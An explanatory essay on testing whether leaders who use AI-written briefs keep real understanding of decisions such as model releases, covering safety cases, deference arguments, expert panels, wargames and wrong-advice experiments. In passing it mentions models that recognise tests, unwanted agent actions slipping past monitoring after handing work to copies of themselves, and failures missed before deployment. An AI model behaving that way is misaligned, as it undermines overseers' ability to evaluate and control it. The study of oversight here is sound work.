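# Measuring whether AI decision support preserves human strategic understanding

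## What it means to understand a decision made with AI help

AI decision support is the analysis, options, forecasts and recommendations that an AI system gives to people who make the final decision. A person has strategic understanding of a decision when they know the reasons for it well enough to explain it, predict what would change it, find its weak points and revise it. Leaders who decide whether to release an AI model, pause a training run or back a law increasingly work from AI-written analysis. They can reach a good decision this way without understanding it, and no one could tell from the decision alone.

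In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. This no longer holds once an AI system can write a coherent case that no person has thought through. AI developers, meanwhile, want more such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues, and treats full safety cases as a longer-term goal.

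The example throughout is an invented nine-member board at an AI developer that makes four release decisions a year. Before each decision, an AI system provides a brief, meaning the document or conversation through which its advice reaches the decision-maker. All nine members vote, which keeps the example simple. Real companies divide the work differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

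Suppose one of its briefs recommends releasing a model to business customers with a one-hour limit on unattended work. The brief's reason is that the company's monitoring caught 95% of unwanted actions in test tasks shorter than an hour but only 70% in longer ones.

### Decision quality, performance with the AI, and unaided grasp

The board approves the release and a year passes without an incident. The approval may have been a good decision, meaning the best choice given the information then available, but the lack of incidents is weak evidence of that because a reckless release can also turn out well. The members may also have performed well with the AI's help, dealing competently with everything the staff put to them while they had the brief open and the system answering questions. Their understanding without the AI is separate, and it shows only when a member has to explain unaided, with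 no access to the AI or to text it has written, why the limit is one hour and not four.

A board member who votes for whatever the brief recommends will match the AI's record exactly but may understand nothing about the decision, while a member with ten years' experience of monitoring systems may understand a great deal and still vote for a worse option than the AI would have picked. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, makes a similar distinction in safety engineering. Automation can improve how the documents behind a decision are produced and reviewed, and it can improve or damage people's understanding of the hazards, assumptions and trade-offs in them, so a process may become more efficient while people understand less. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on AI-assisted programming, where working code can accumulate faster than the programmer's understanding of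 it, and the gap appears when something needs repair. Bloomfield acknowledges that this evidence concerns programmers, and how far it applies to a board is unknown.

Asking the members whether they understand a decision is not enough to show that they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent brief can encourage this illusion because readers can easily mistake the clarity of the text for their own understanding.

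### Elgin's account

Bloomfield takes a definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose book *True Enough* (2017) covers understanding in science, mathematics and the arts. On Elgin's definition, to understand a topic is to commit oneself to a broad, connected body of information that is grounded in fact, that responds to reasons and evidence, and that "enables nontrivial inference, argument, and perhaps action". The last clause is the most useful for designing a test, because it distinguishes people who can use the information from those who have merely read it.

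Elgin calls this practical hold on a topic "grasp." She compares the body of information to a fabric in which many commitments support one another, unlike a chain from evidence to conclusion, which would break at its weakest link. Adding facts does not by itself strengthen the fabric, and a simpler account with fewer facts sometimes conveys more. Elgin also makes the unusual claim that understanding regularly rests on false statements. A "felicitous falsehood" is a simplification whose departure from the truth brings out something important. OpenAI's scheme for cyber risk, which sorts models into three tiers, can illustrate this. No model's ability really comes in three steps, but the steps make it easier to see when safeguards must change. A person who understands the scheme knows that it simplifies and roughly where it would mislead.

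Such an account must also be tied to the world through examples that actually have the feature they stand for, as a swatch has the colour of the cloth. In a safety decision, test results, incidents and operating experience can serve as these examples. The parts of the account must also reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which each part is reasonable in light of the others and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. This equilibrium is provisional, and new evidence that does not fit should lead to a revision.

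Coherence is part of understanding, but it is also the quality that a polished but mistaken account most easily displays. Elgin thinks sustained confabulation is harder than philosophers tend to suppose, because confabulators have to ignore much of what they would ordinarily take into account. Bloomfield is less reassured, noting that conspiracy theories can be both consistent and convincing, and cites the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that when something unprecedented happens, people's first impulse is to force it into their old categories. The danger is greater than Elgin's argument allows for a board that reads AI-written briefs, because readers of a smooth brief may never see the awkward facts that a human confabulator would have to work to suppress.

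### Five capabilities

Grasp is an inner state, and a tester can observe only its outward signs. Barrett and colleagues propose five things that a person with sufficient grasp should be able to do. Applied to the one-hour limit, they look like this:

| Capability | General meaning | What a board member could do unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Show how the gap between 95% and 70% leads to a time limit |
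| Explain | Give a coherent account in one's own words | Tell a sceptical regulator why customers may use the model at all |
| Predict | Work out how the case would change under altered conditions | Say what should happen to the limit if monitoring of short tasks fell to 80% |
| Challenge | Find weak points and produce plausible objections | Ask whether the model recognised the test tasks as tests |
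| Revise | Say how the case or the decision would have to change, and whether that is feasible | Set out new terms of release after a serious failure in a 40-minute task |

These capabilities apply to more than the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues list four things a decision-maker must understand: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why that decision was posed rather than another. They treat the last as a prerequisite. A member could understand everything written about the one-hour limit and still not notice that the better question was whether to release the model in stages.

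The trial behind the proposal used a fictional robotics company, whose team wanted to let an AI agent write product code. While working through the analysis, the team found that it could not make a convincing case for deployment as first planned. It widened its description of the system to include the surrounding controls, and replaced the deployment decision with a less critical one, whether to invest in further controls and evidence. This is revision in the strong sense, because the team changed the question as well as its answer. The team also designed tests for all five capabilities, as part of a Personal Understanding Statement in which decision-makers set out and defend what they understand, but nobody took the tests. The five capabilities are therefore a reasoned proposal, and no results yet show that they distinguish people who understand a decision from people who do not. Barrett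 and colleagues suspect that prediction will prove especially important. There is good reason to agree, because someone can memorise an explanation from the brief but would have to work out the answer to a new "what if" question.

### Why governance decisions are hard to test

A hospital that wants to know how well its radiologists read scans can compare thousands of readings with later diagnoses. Nobody can do this for a release board. A board that makes four decisions a year will have made only twenty after five years, and by then the models, the threats and probably some of the members will have changed. Some decisions also have no precedent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems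 without a person guiding each step.

A release can also happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves on. Staging lets decision-makers learn before the public is exposed, but the evidence can still come late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that staff had begun to use on a limited basis. Their use revealed failures that the evaluations before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Whether the people who first allowed internal use decided badly depends on what the earlier tests gave them reason to expect, not on the failures found later.

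Decision makers also don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If releasing it would have been harmless, no event will ever reveal that. A board may therefore stay too cautious for years without being corrected, though it will at least sometimes find out when it has been too bold.

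Even complete information about the model would not always show who was right. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If such a model later proved to be below the threshold, the caution would not have been a mistake, because a safety margin deliberately allows for some false alarms.

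Legislators face the same problem over a longer period. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They add that safety testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Anyone grading leaders by the results of their decisions would have few results to use, most of them late and many ambiguous. Testing what leaders understand when they make a decision avoids part of this difficulty, but the tester must then determine what counts as a right answer.

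### Whether leaders need to understand at all

One might object that the effort is misplaced because, if the AI judges better than the board, the board should follow it, and the members' understanding matters no more than a patient's grasp of pharmacology. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the purest form of this argument, "AI preemptionism", which holds that when an AI system is a reliable authority in a domain, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed against them. This view is supported by the track-record argument, according to which anyone who mixes their own less reliable judgement into that of a more reliable authority will be less accurate than if they deferred.

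Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right 90% of the time and a board member 70%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those and the member on 7. Always following the AI gives 90 right answers. A member who overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets 80, while one who overrides it only when it is wrong gets 97. Overriding helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the member picks, and it is wrong in only about one in five of the disagreements. On these figures, understanding is useful when it helps the member recognize the AI's errors, and a member who can't recognize them should follow the advice.

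The gap in ability may also widen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that well-curated AI advice could radically improve on unaided human judgement, even on political and ethical questions. They also expect consequential decisions to arrive faster than human institutions were built to handle. Requiring nine people to understand each decision takes time, and delay can also harm people.

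The track-record argument is harder to apply to release decisions than to medical scans, however. With four releases a year and no view of the alternatives, nobody can count how often the AI was right. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a system could earn trust on forecasts and on problems with checkable answers, and that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. That may be so, but the board would have to assume, without being able to check, that skill at the first kind of question carries over to the second. Lange, who rejects preemptionism, thinks that few current systems meet the conditions for this sort of authority, and that narrow medical-imaging tools come closest because they have been clinically validated in a well-defined domain.

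Another objection to deferring to AI concerns accountability and does not depend on the AI's error rate. Bloomfield generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation that the people who decide should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. If a board member can say only that the system recommended release, the public has nobody to question. Defenders of deference can answer that leaders have always approved things they did not fully understand, and can be responsible for choosing a good adviser. This answer has some force, but leaders must still understand enough to say why this adviser deserves trust on this question.

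Human understanding also provides a check on AI errors. Bloomfield warns that AI-written safety arguments may be plausible but wrong in ways that reviewers find hard to detect. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs that a human expert is struggling, such as hesitation or a visible gap in the reasoning. Many systems now write out their reasons, which weakens this point, although those may not be the reasons that produced the answer. A second AI system could check the first, and often should. In release decisions, though, the system that writes the brief and the one that checks it may both be closely related to the model under review, so all three could share a blind spot. A person who understands the case is also fallible, but provides a different kind of check.

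The board also needs to understand its decision in case circumstances change. OpenAI's framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. An AI system can draft that list and watch for those conditions afterwards, but an event that nobody listed is harder to catch. If the board's members know why they set the limit at one hour, they have some chance of recognising that an odd report from a customer is relevant to it. Otherwise, they must hope that someone thinks to ask the AI again. They need this understanding even when time is short. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves argue that some challenges will arrive before AI is fit to manage them, and cite Robert F. Kennedy's judgement that the decision in the Cuban missile crisis would have been riskier if it had been forced within a day.

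Lange's own position lies between preemption and independence. By default the user defers to a proven system, except in four situations: the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved itself; there is evidence of bias or recurring error; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as treating the AI's output as one contribution among the user's reasons, but outside the four exceptions the user still defers, so the position is closer to preemptionism than that description suggests. It differs mainly in requiring the user to understand enough to recognize the exceptions. For example, to notice that a brief on long unattended tasks rests on tests of short ones, a member must understand both the brief and the tests.

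Barrett and colleagues allow something similar, which they call "warranted deference". A member need not be able to reconstruct every technical evaluation, provided they understand its role in the argument and can defend their trust in those who understand the evaluation itself. They leave open how far this may go, since a chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. There is no general answer, but the arguments above suggest a limit for the invented board. Its members can defer on how the monitoring software works, but they need to understand for themselves what the 95% figure stands for, what the release depends on, and what would make them withdraw it. Without that understanding they could not tell when deference had stopped being safe, so even people who favour deference have reason to test for it.

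### Five measures, and the terms for judging them

Five measures bear on whether the board has this understanding.

- **Deliberately wrong advice:** testers have the AI recommend a bad option in a simulated decision and record whether members go along with it.
- **Planted errors:** testers put a known flaw into a brief on purpose and see whether the reader finds it.
- **Reliance:** testers compare members' judgements with the AI's advice, when it is right and when it is wrong, to see how far the final judgement follows it.
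- **Unaided explanation and defence:** members give the reasons for a decision and answer objections with neither the AI nor its text to hand.
- **Repeated tests over time:** testers examine unaided performance at intervals, to see whether it improves or declines as people go on using the AI.

Reliance on AI advice can be good or bad. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A member who follows the AI nine times out of ten may have that bias, or may have checked the advice each time and found it sound, and counting agreements is not enough to tell which.

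Any of the five measures can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the same person is tested again. Validity is how well it reflects what it is meant to measure. If the board took a quiz on the figures in the brief, a member with a good memory might score 90% every time, which would make the quiz reliable. But the same member might have no idea what to do if monitoring of short tasks fell to 80%, so the quiz would have little validity as a measure of strategic understanding.

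## Building test cases when nobody knows the right answer

Each of the five measures needs a case, which is a decision for the members to work on, and an answer key, which is whatever the tester treats as the right answer. The key is easy to write for a quiz on the figures in a brief, because the figures are on the page, but not for a question like whether one hour was the right limit. For such questions, testers can look for a key in the outcomes of past decisions, forecasts that resolve within months, the ratings of an expert panel, or an invented scenario whose facts they control.

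### Past decisions with known outcomes

A tester can take a real decision, give members only the documents available when it was made, and compare their answers with what happened next. The material is realistic, and much of it already exists. One suitable case is OpenAI's model for long tasks, whose failures came to light only after staff had begun using it. Members would see only the evaluations that existed before staff got access.

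Test cases built from past decisions are prone to hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how it ended judged that ending to have been more likely than readers who weren't told. The same bias can affect whoever assembles the case file, who will tend to keep the warning that mattered and leave out the many that came to nothing. Ideally someone who doesn't know the outcome would choose the documents, but in a small industry that person is hard to find, and board members may recognise the case however well the tester disguises it.

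The AI's training data may also include reports of how the event turned out. Its advice will then look far-sighted, and a member who simply follows it will look wise. A commenter on *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, a forum post about predicting research results, describes a check that would also work here. The tester gives the model only a paper's title and authors, asks for every detail it can recall, and compares the answer with the guesses of a model whose training ended before the paper appeared. For a board case, the tester would give the company's name and the date of the decision instead. If the newer model does much better than the older one, the case is spoiled. If it does no better, the tester has some reassurance but not proof, since the full file might still trigger recall that the name and date did not.

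Even a clear outcome may measure the wrong thing. *TastyBench*, which tests whether AI models can pick out promising research, ranks papers by "citation velocity", the slope of a line fitted to a paper's citations over time. This answer key requires no experts, but papers also gather citations because their topic is fashionable. The nearest equivalent for a release is the number of incidents, which depends partly on luck. Past decisions therefore provide better answers to narrower questions, such as which assumption in the file proved false and whether a careful reader could have doubted it at the time.

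### Forecasts inside the decision

Every release decision relies on predictions, some of which can be checked soon. The one-hour limit is based on the prediction that monitoring will work about as well on customers' tasks as it did in tests. Before the vote, each member could write down the probability that an audit of customer sessions three months later will find that monitoring caught fewer than 90% of unwanted actions.

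The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A member who wrote 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the audit finds the shortfall and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't, while a member who always writes 50% scores 0.25 every time. Members also have a reason to answer honestly, because someone who believes 20% can't improve their expected score by writing any other number.

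This answer key comes from real outcomes, an advantage no panel or scenario has, but it covers only part of the decision. If the board refuses the release, the forecast about customers never resolves, so a bold board has more forecasts scored, right or wrong, than a cautious one. The harms that worry the board most are too rare to show up in three months. A member may also copy the AI's number, or reach an accurate one through bad reasoning. The tester should collect forecasts before the brief arrives and ask each member for a sentence on what would change theirs. A handful of forecasts is still too small a sample to show much about any one member.

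### Expert panels, and how far experts agree

When no event can settle a question, testers usually turn to experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree on which AI safety research proposals are better, a task fairly similar to a release board's. They were building a benchmark for AI models and needed human preferences as the answer key.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, who rated 135 AI-written proposals answering 45 prompts. Four researchers judged the three proposals for each prompt. Each read the proposals alone, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers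 in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

When the researchers first scored alone, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. It was lower with only one of these steps, at 59% for strong-confidence judgements before discussion and 49% for discussion without the confidence filter. The filter kept only 65 of 353 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate 77% agreement on those 92 pairs, and think this is slightly too low because of how they had to calculate it.

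A board member with judgement equal to these researchers' would therefore match the answer key on about three-quarters of the clearest questions and about half of the unfiltered ones, so even the researchers would not reach a pass mark of 90%.

A simple model shows how much a larger panel would help. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. Agreement of 53% implies that each expert is right only about 62% of the time, and a majority of three would still be wrong on almost a third of the questions. Real panels will do worse, because experts with similar training make similar mistakes, and on some questions neither option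 is better.

Some designers set contested questions aside. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) requires at least three experts and 60% agreement, and treats anything below that as ambiguous. If agreement here means the share of experts who back the most popular answer, a panel of three or five can never exclude a yes-or-no question, because three experts always split at least two to one (67%) and five always split at least three to two (60%). Four out of five is a more useful minimum, but a stricter rule removes the hard questions, and a release board meets mostly hard ones.

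The recorded discussions in TASTE suggest a better use for a panel. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the disagreements by cause. Better preparation might have prevented 37% of them, in which one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, both found the proposal confusing, or the prompt was ambiguous. In another 44%, the researchers held different beliefs about how AI systems behave, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful writing will not remove those differences, and an answer key based on one group's views would count the other group's disagreement as a lack of understanding.

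It is safer to ask a panel of experts which answers a competent person could defend than to ask which answer is best. Testers can then mark an answer wrong only if nearly every expert rejects it, and give most of the marks for the reasoning behind it.

*TASTE* may also understate how much a panel would agree if it had more time. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which the commenter considered too little to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports that estimate, since it allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every fifteen proposals. A panel writing the answer key for one board case can spend a day on it. It is unknown whether a day would raise agreement much, because more time corrects misreadings more easily than it resolves differences in values.

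### Invented scenarios and rehearsals with senior people

Designers who invent a scenario know its facts because they wrote them. They can decide that monitoring fails in a certain situation, put the evidence in an appendix, and see who finds it. But they still do not know how much risk the board should accept, so they can score answers to factual questions with more confidence than the final choice. Players can also pick up the designers' own assumptions from the scenario. If the designers never imagined that staff would approve a safety check without scrutiny, players will face no consequences for relying on that check.

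Senior people will probably sit through a rehearsal controlled tightly enough to compare them, since national security researchers have been running such rehearsals for years. Two of the exercises below, from 2023 and 2024, are out of date as far as AI is concerned, but their designs are still worth copying.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The exercises simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Green and Purple, which the designers invented so that players would bring fewer opinions about real countries. The designers randomly assigned players to two rooms and gave both rooms the same packet, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. In the first of three rounds,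 players chose three responses from a menu of 24. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did, so both rooms faced the same events.

CSIS found no significant difference between the rooms' first-round strategies and concluded that the balance of AI capabilities had not altered them. A game with 29 players is too small to support that conclusion. With about fifteen people in each room, all influenced by the same conversation, CSIS could have missed even a fairly large effect. The design is still sound, and a board could use it with two versions of a brief.

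The 2024 game, run by researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, was much larger. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. Teams could choose among 21 actions over two moves. Before the first move, each team received a briefing on a new AI-enabled weapon, with the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training each randomly described as high or low. The team then set rules for using the weapon. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomized whether China then escalated or held to the status quo.

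A team's choices in the first move didn't change the second, so all 48 teams could be compared on the same problem. Changing China's posture affected what teams did, but changing the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training had no detectable effect. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action was best. It is therefore suited to studying how groups differ, but it can't show whether anyone chose well.

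Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, tested people one scenario at a time. According to the university's VCU Wilder School, almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals responded to a scenario in which a foreign government interfered in an election. Whyte assigned them to one of three versions, with human hackers alone, hackers using AI, or an AI program directing the whole operation. He looked at how readily they acted, how much more intelligence they requested, and whether they followed their training. Requests for information are worth measuring in other tests too, because a board member who asks for the right missing fact has shown some grasp of the case without having to explain it.

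Whyte's use of professional training as a standard is harder to copy because there is no established doctrine for releasing AI models. The make-up of his sample is also uncertain, because the school lists participants from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, while the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) describes decision-makers from across the United States.

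For the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross closely replicated the interface and functions of an AI system that supports military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human officers. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved more strikes when the source was human, especially where many civilians might die, and that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, is more cautious and says that explanations reduced the gap.

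Using a replica in rehearsals addresses the common complaint that people behave differently with an unfamiliar tool, but not the complaint that they behave differently when someone is watching. A reader of Schneier's post raised the second complaint, citing reports mentioned in the study that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Approval rates also can't show whether officers who approve fewer of the AI's targets are rejecting good advice or catching bad advice. Telling these apart would require an answer key showing which targets were sound. Shereshevsky himself calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

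A scripted opponent gives every group the same crisis, but players may notice that their moves have no effect. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played five turns of an Arctic crisis against an AI system in the role of Russia. The AI could respond to their moves, although some players felt it kept adding pressure whatever they did. The exercise was meant to test the AI, but Wolfe had no real Russian decisions to compare with the AI's and relied on the judgement of the attachés and outside specialists. They agreed on some points but raised widely different concerns on others, much as the TASTE researchers did. A script is the better choice for a board of nine, because two groups that have faced different crises can't be compared.

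### Building one case for the board

The exercises above supply most of what the invented board needs, but not an answer key. Its designers can build a case in six steps, using a new model and the new question of whether the company should raise the limit on unattended work from one hour to four.

The designers start with a fact sheet that lists everything true in the scenario, and members receive only part of it. In the scenario's tests, the model took 500 unwanted actions, and monitoring caught 450 (90%). Monitoring caught 384 of the 400 actions in tasks shorter than an hour (96%) and 66 of the 100 in longer tasks (66%). The board can keep the present limit, allow four hours for everyone, or run a three-month trial in which three customers get four hours and an employee must approve the work at the end of each hour.

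**Hidden facts.** Two items on the sheet are left out of the members' file. Of the 34 actions that monitoring missed in longer tasks, 30 came after the model had handed part of the job to a copy of itself. When staff tried out the hourly approval, they passed 49 of 50 checks in under half a minute. The file does mention that the model can hand over work and that a staff trial took place, because without these clues members could find the hidden facts only by luck. A facilitator has both facts and reads one out to any member who asks a question it answers. After the first vote, the facilitator tells everyone about the handovers, however they voted, as the Stanford designers did with the misfire.

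**Brief.** The AI system receives the open facts and writes a brief recommending the trial, in the board's usual format. The designers check each sentence against the fact sheet and then freeze the text. This base version should be accurate throughout, so that a version with a bad recommendation or a planted error differs from it in only one respect, like the two packets in the CSIS game. If members normally question the AI in conversation, the designers should log each conversation, since members will get different answers. The designers must also store the fact sheet and the key where the AI can't read them.

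Most of the answer key follows from the fact sheet. The overall catch rate of 90% is a poor guide to four-hour tasks because four-fifths of the actions behind it came from short ones. If half of customers' unwanted actions came in long tasks, the overall rate would fall to 81%, midway between 96% for short tasks and 66% for long ones. Only the choice among the three options needs a panel. Five outside experts read the whole fact sheet, mark each option as defensible or not, discuss, and mark again. If at least four reject an option, the testers may count a vote for it as an error. Otherwise the vote doesn't affect the score.

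The scoring sheet has one question for each of the five capabilities that Barrett and colleagues propose. A full answer gets two marks and a partial answer gets one.

| Capability | Question | What earns two marks | Where the key comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why is the 90% figure weak support for a four-hour limit? | Most of the actions came in short tasks, so the average hides the 66% | Fact sheet |
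| Explain | What would you tell a customer who wants four hours now? | An account in the member's own words that ties the limit to what monitoring misses | Sample answers the panel has marked |
| Predict | What happens to the catch rate if half the unwanted actions come in long tasks? | About 81%, with the reasoning | Arithmetic |
| Challenge | What is the weakest point of the proposed trial? | Hourly approval may become a formality, or another objection the panel accepts | Hidden fact and panel |
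| Revise | Now that you know about the handovers, what would you change? | Consider restricting handovers, and first ask how often the *caught* actions also followed one | Hidden fact |

The last answer is the hardest, because 30 out of 34 can sound decisive when it isn't. If nearly every long task involves a handover, the caught actions will show the same pattern even if handovers aren't to blame. A member who sees this has understood the evidence better than the brief requires. Two people should mark the answers separately, without knowing who wrote them or which version of the brief the writer had.

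**Pilot.** The designers should test the case on other people before anyone on the board sees it. After a pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions showed the need to remove confounding influences, the Australian Army Research Centre ran a more tightly controlled experiment. The designers could use nine employees for their own pilot. Three monitoring engineers and three managers would get the full case, and three other managers would get only the questions. The engineers should do best. If managers who never saw the case can answer a question, its wording gives the answer away. The designers should also ask everyone which passages they misread, since misreading caused about a sixth of the disagreements in TASTE. The expert panel should sit the test too, because if an expert loses marks for a good answer, the answer key has a fault.

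Nine people are too few to establish the test's reliability, though they are enough to expose a bad question. The designers should also write a second version of the case, with different numbers and a different hidden cause, before the board takes the original, because no member can come to the same case fresh twice.

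## Testing decisions when the AI is deliberately wrong

The board's designers now have a case, an answer key and an accurate brief. To find out how members decide when the advice is bad, they write a second brief that recommends an option the expert panel rejected. Some members get the accurate brief, some get the wrong one and some get none. Everyone has the same file of evidence and votes alone, and the testers score each vote against the answer key.

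The three groups should be as alike as possible. The designers can rank the nine members by technical knowledge, divide the ranking into three sets of three, and draw lots to assign one member of each set to each group. Three votes per group would still show very little, so the designers should write three cases and rotate the type of advice each group receives. Each member then decides one case with sound advice, one with wrong advice and one with none, which gives the testers nine votes for each condition.

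### What each comparison shows

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested all three conditions in one experiment with 359 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes more thought. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

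People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals similarly found that correct AI support raised accuracy and wrong support lowered it below the unaided level.

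The gap between scores with correct and wrong advice, about 40 points, measures how much people's answers depended on the chatbot being right. Only a comparison with the group that had no advice can show whether the chatbot helped. If that group had scored 75%, the same gap would mean that correct advice added nothing and wrong advice did great harm. If it had scored 30%, correct advice would have helped a lot and wrong advice would have done no harm.

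A tester can also use the three figures to work out how accurate the AI must be to help on average. If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, people with access to it should score 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*), which equals the unaided 45.8 when *p* is about 0.36. On these puzzles, even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could have raised the average score, provided people kept trusting it as much as they did in the experiment. This is little reassurance for a release board, because one reckless release can do more harm than several good decisions can offset.

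The unaided group's results also show that agreement with a wrong chatbot overstates its influence, which is commonly missed. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. But people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, so some of those who agreed with it would have made the same mistake without it.

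Advice can be flawed and still be better than the alternative. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three AI assistants. They instructed one assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. If the researchers had compared only those two assistants, they would have seen little difference and might have concluded that people ignored both. However, the control group also had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show that the flawed assistant was better than no AI.

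### Physicians with altered advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 to test whether physicians trained in AI resist its wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

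Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

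The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate how much an error lowers the score on the case it appears in. Half of the altered group's cases contained no error, so if the errors affected only the cases they were in, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. The drop would be smaller if noticing one error made physicians distrust sound recommendations too, and larger if it made them read everything more carefully. NEJM Clinician also reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some physicians who never saw an error.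 All of a board's members receive the brief, so fewer of them would avoid exposure to its errors.

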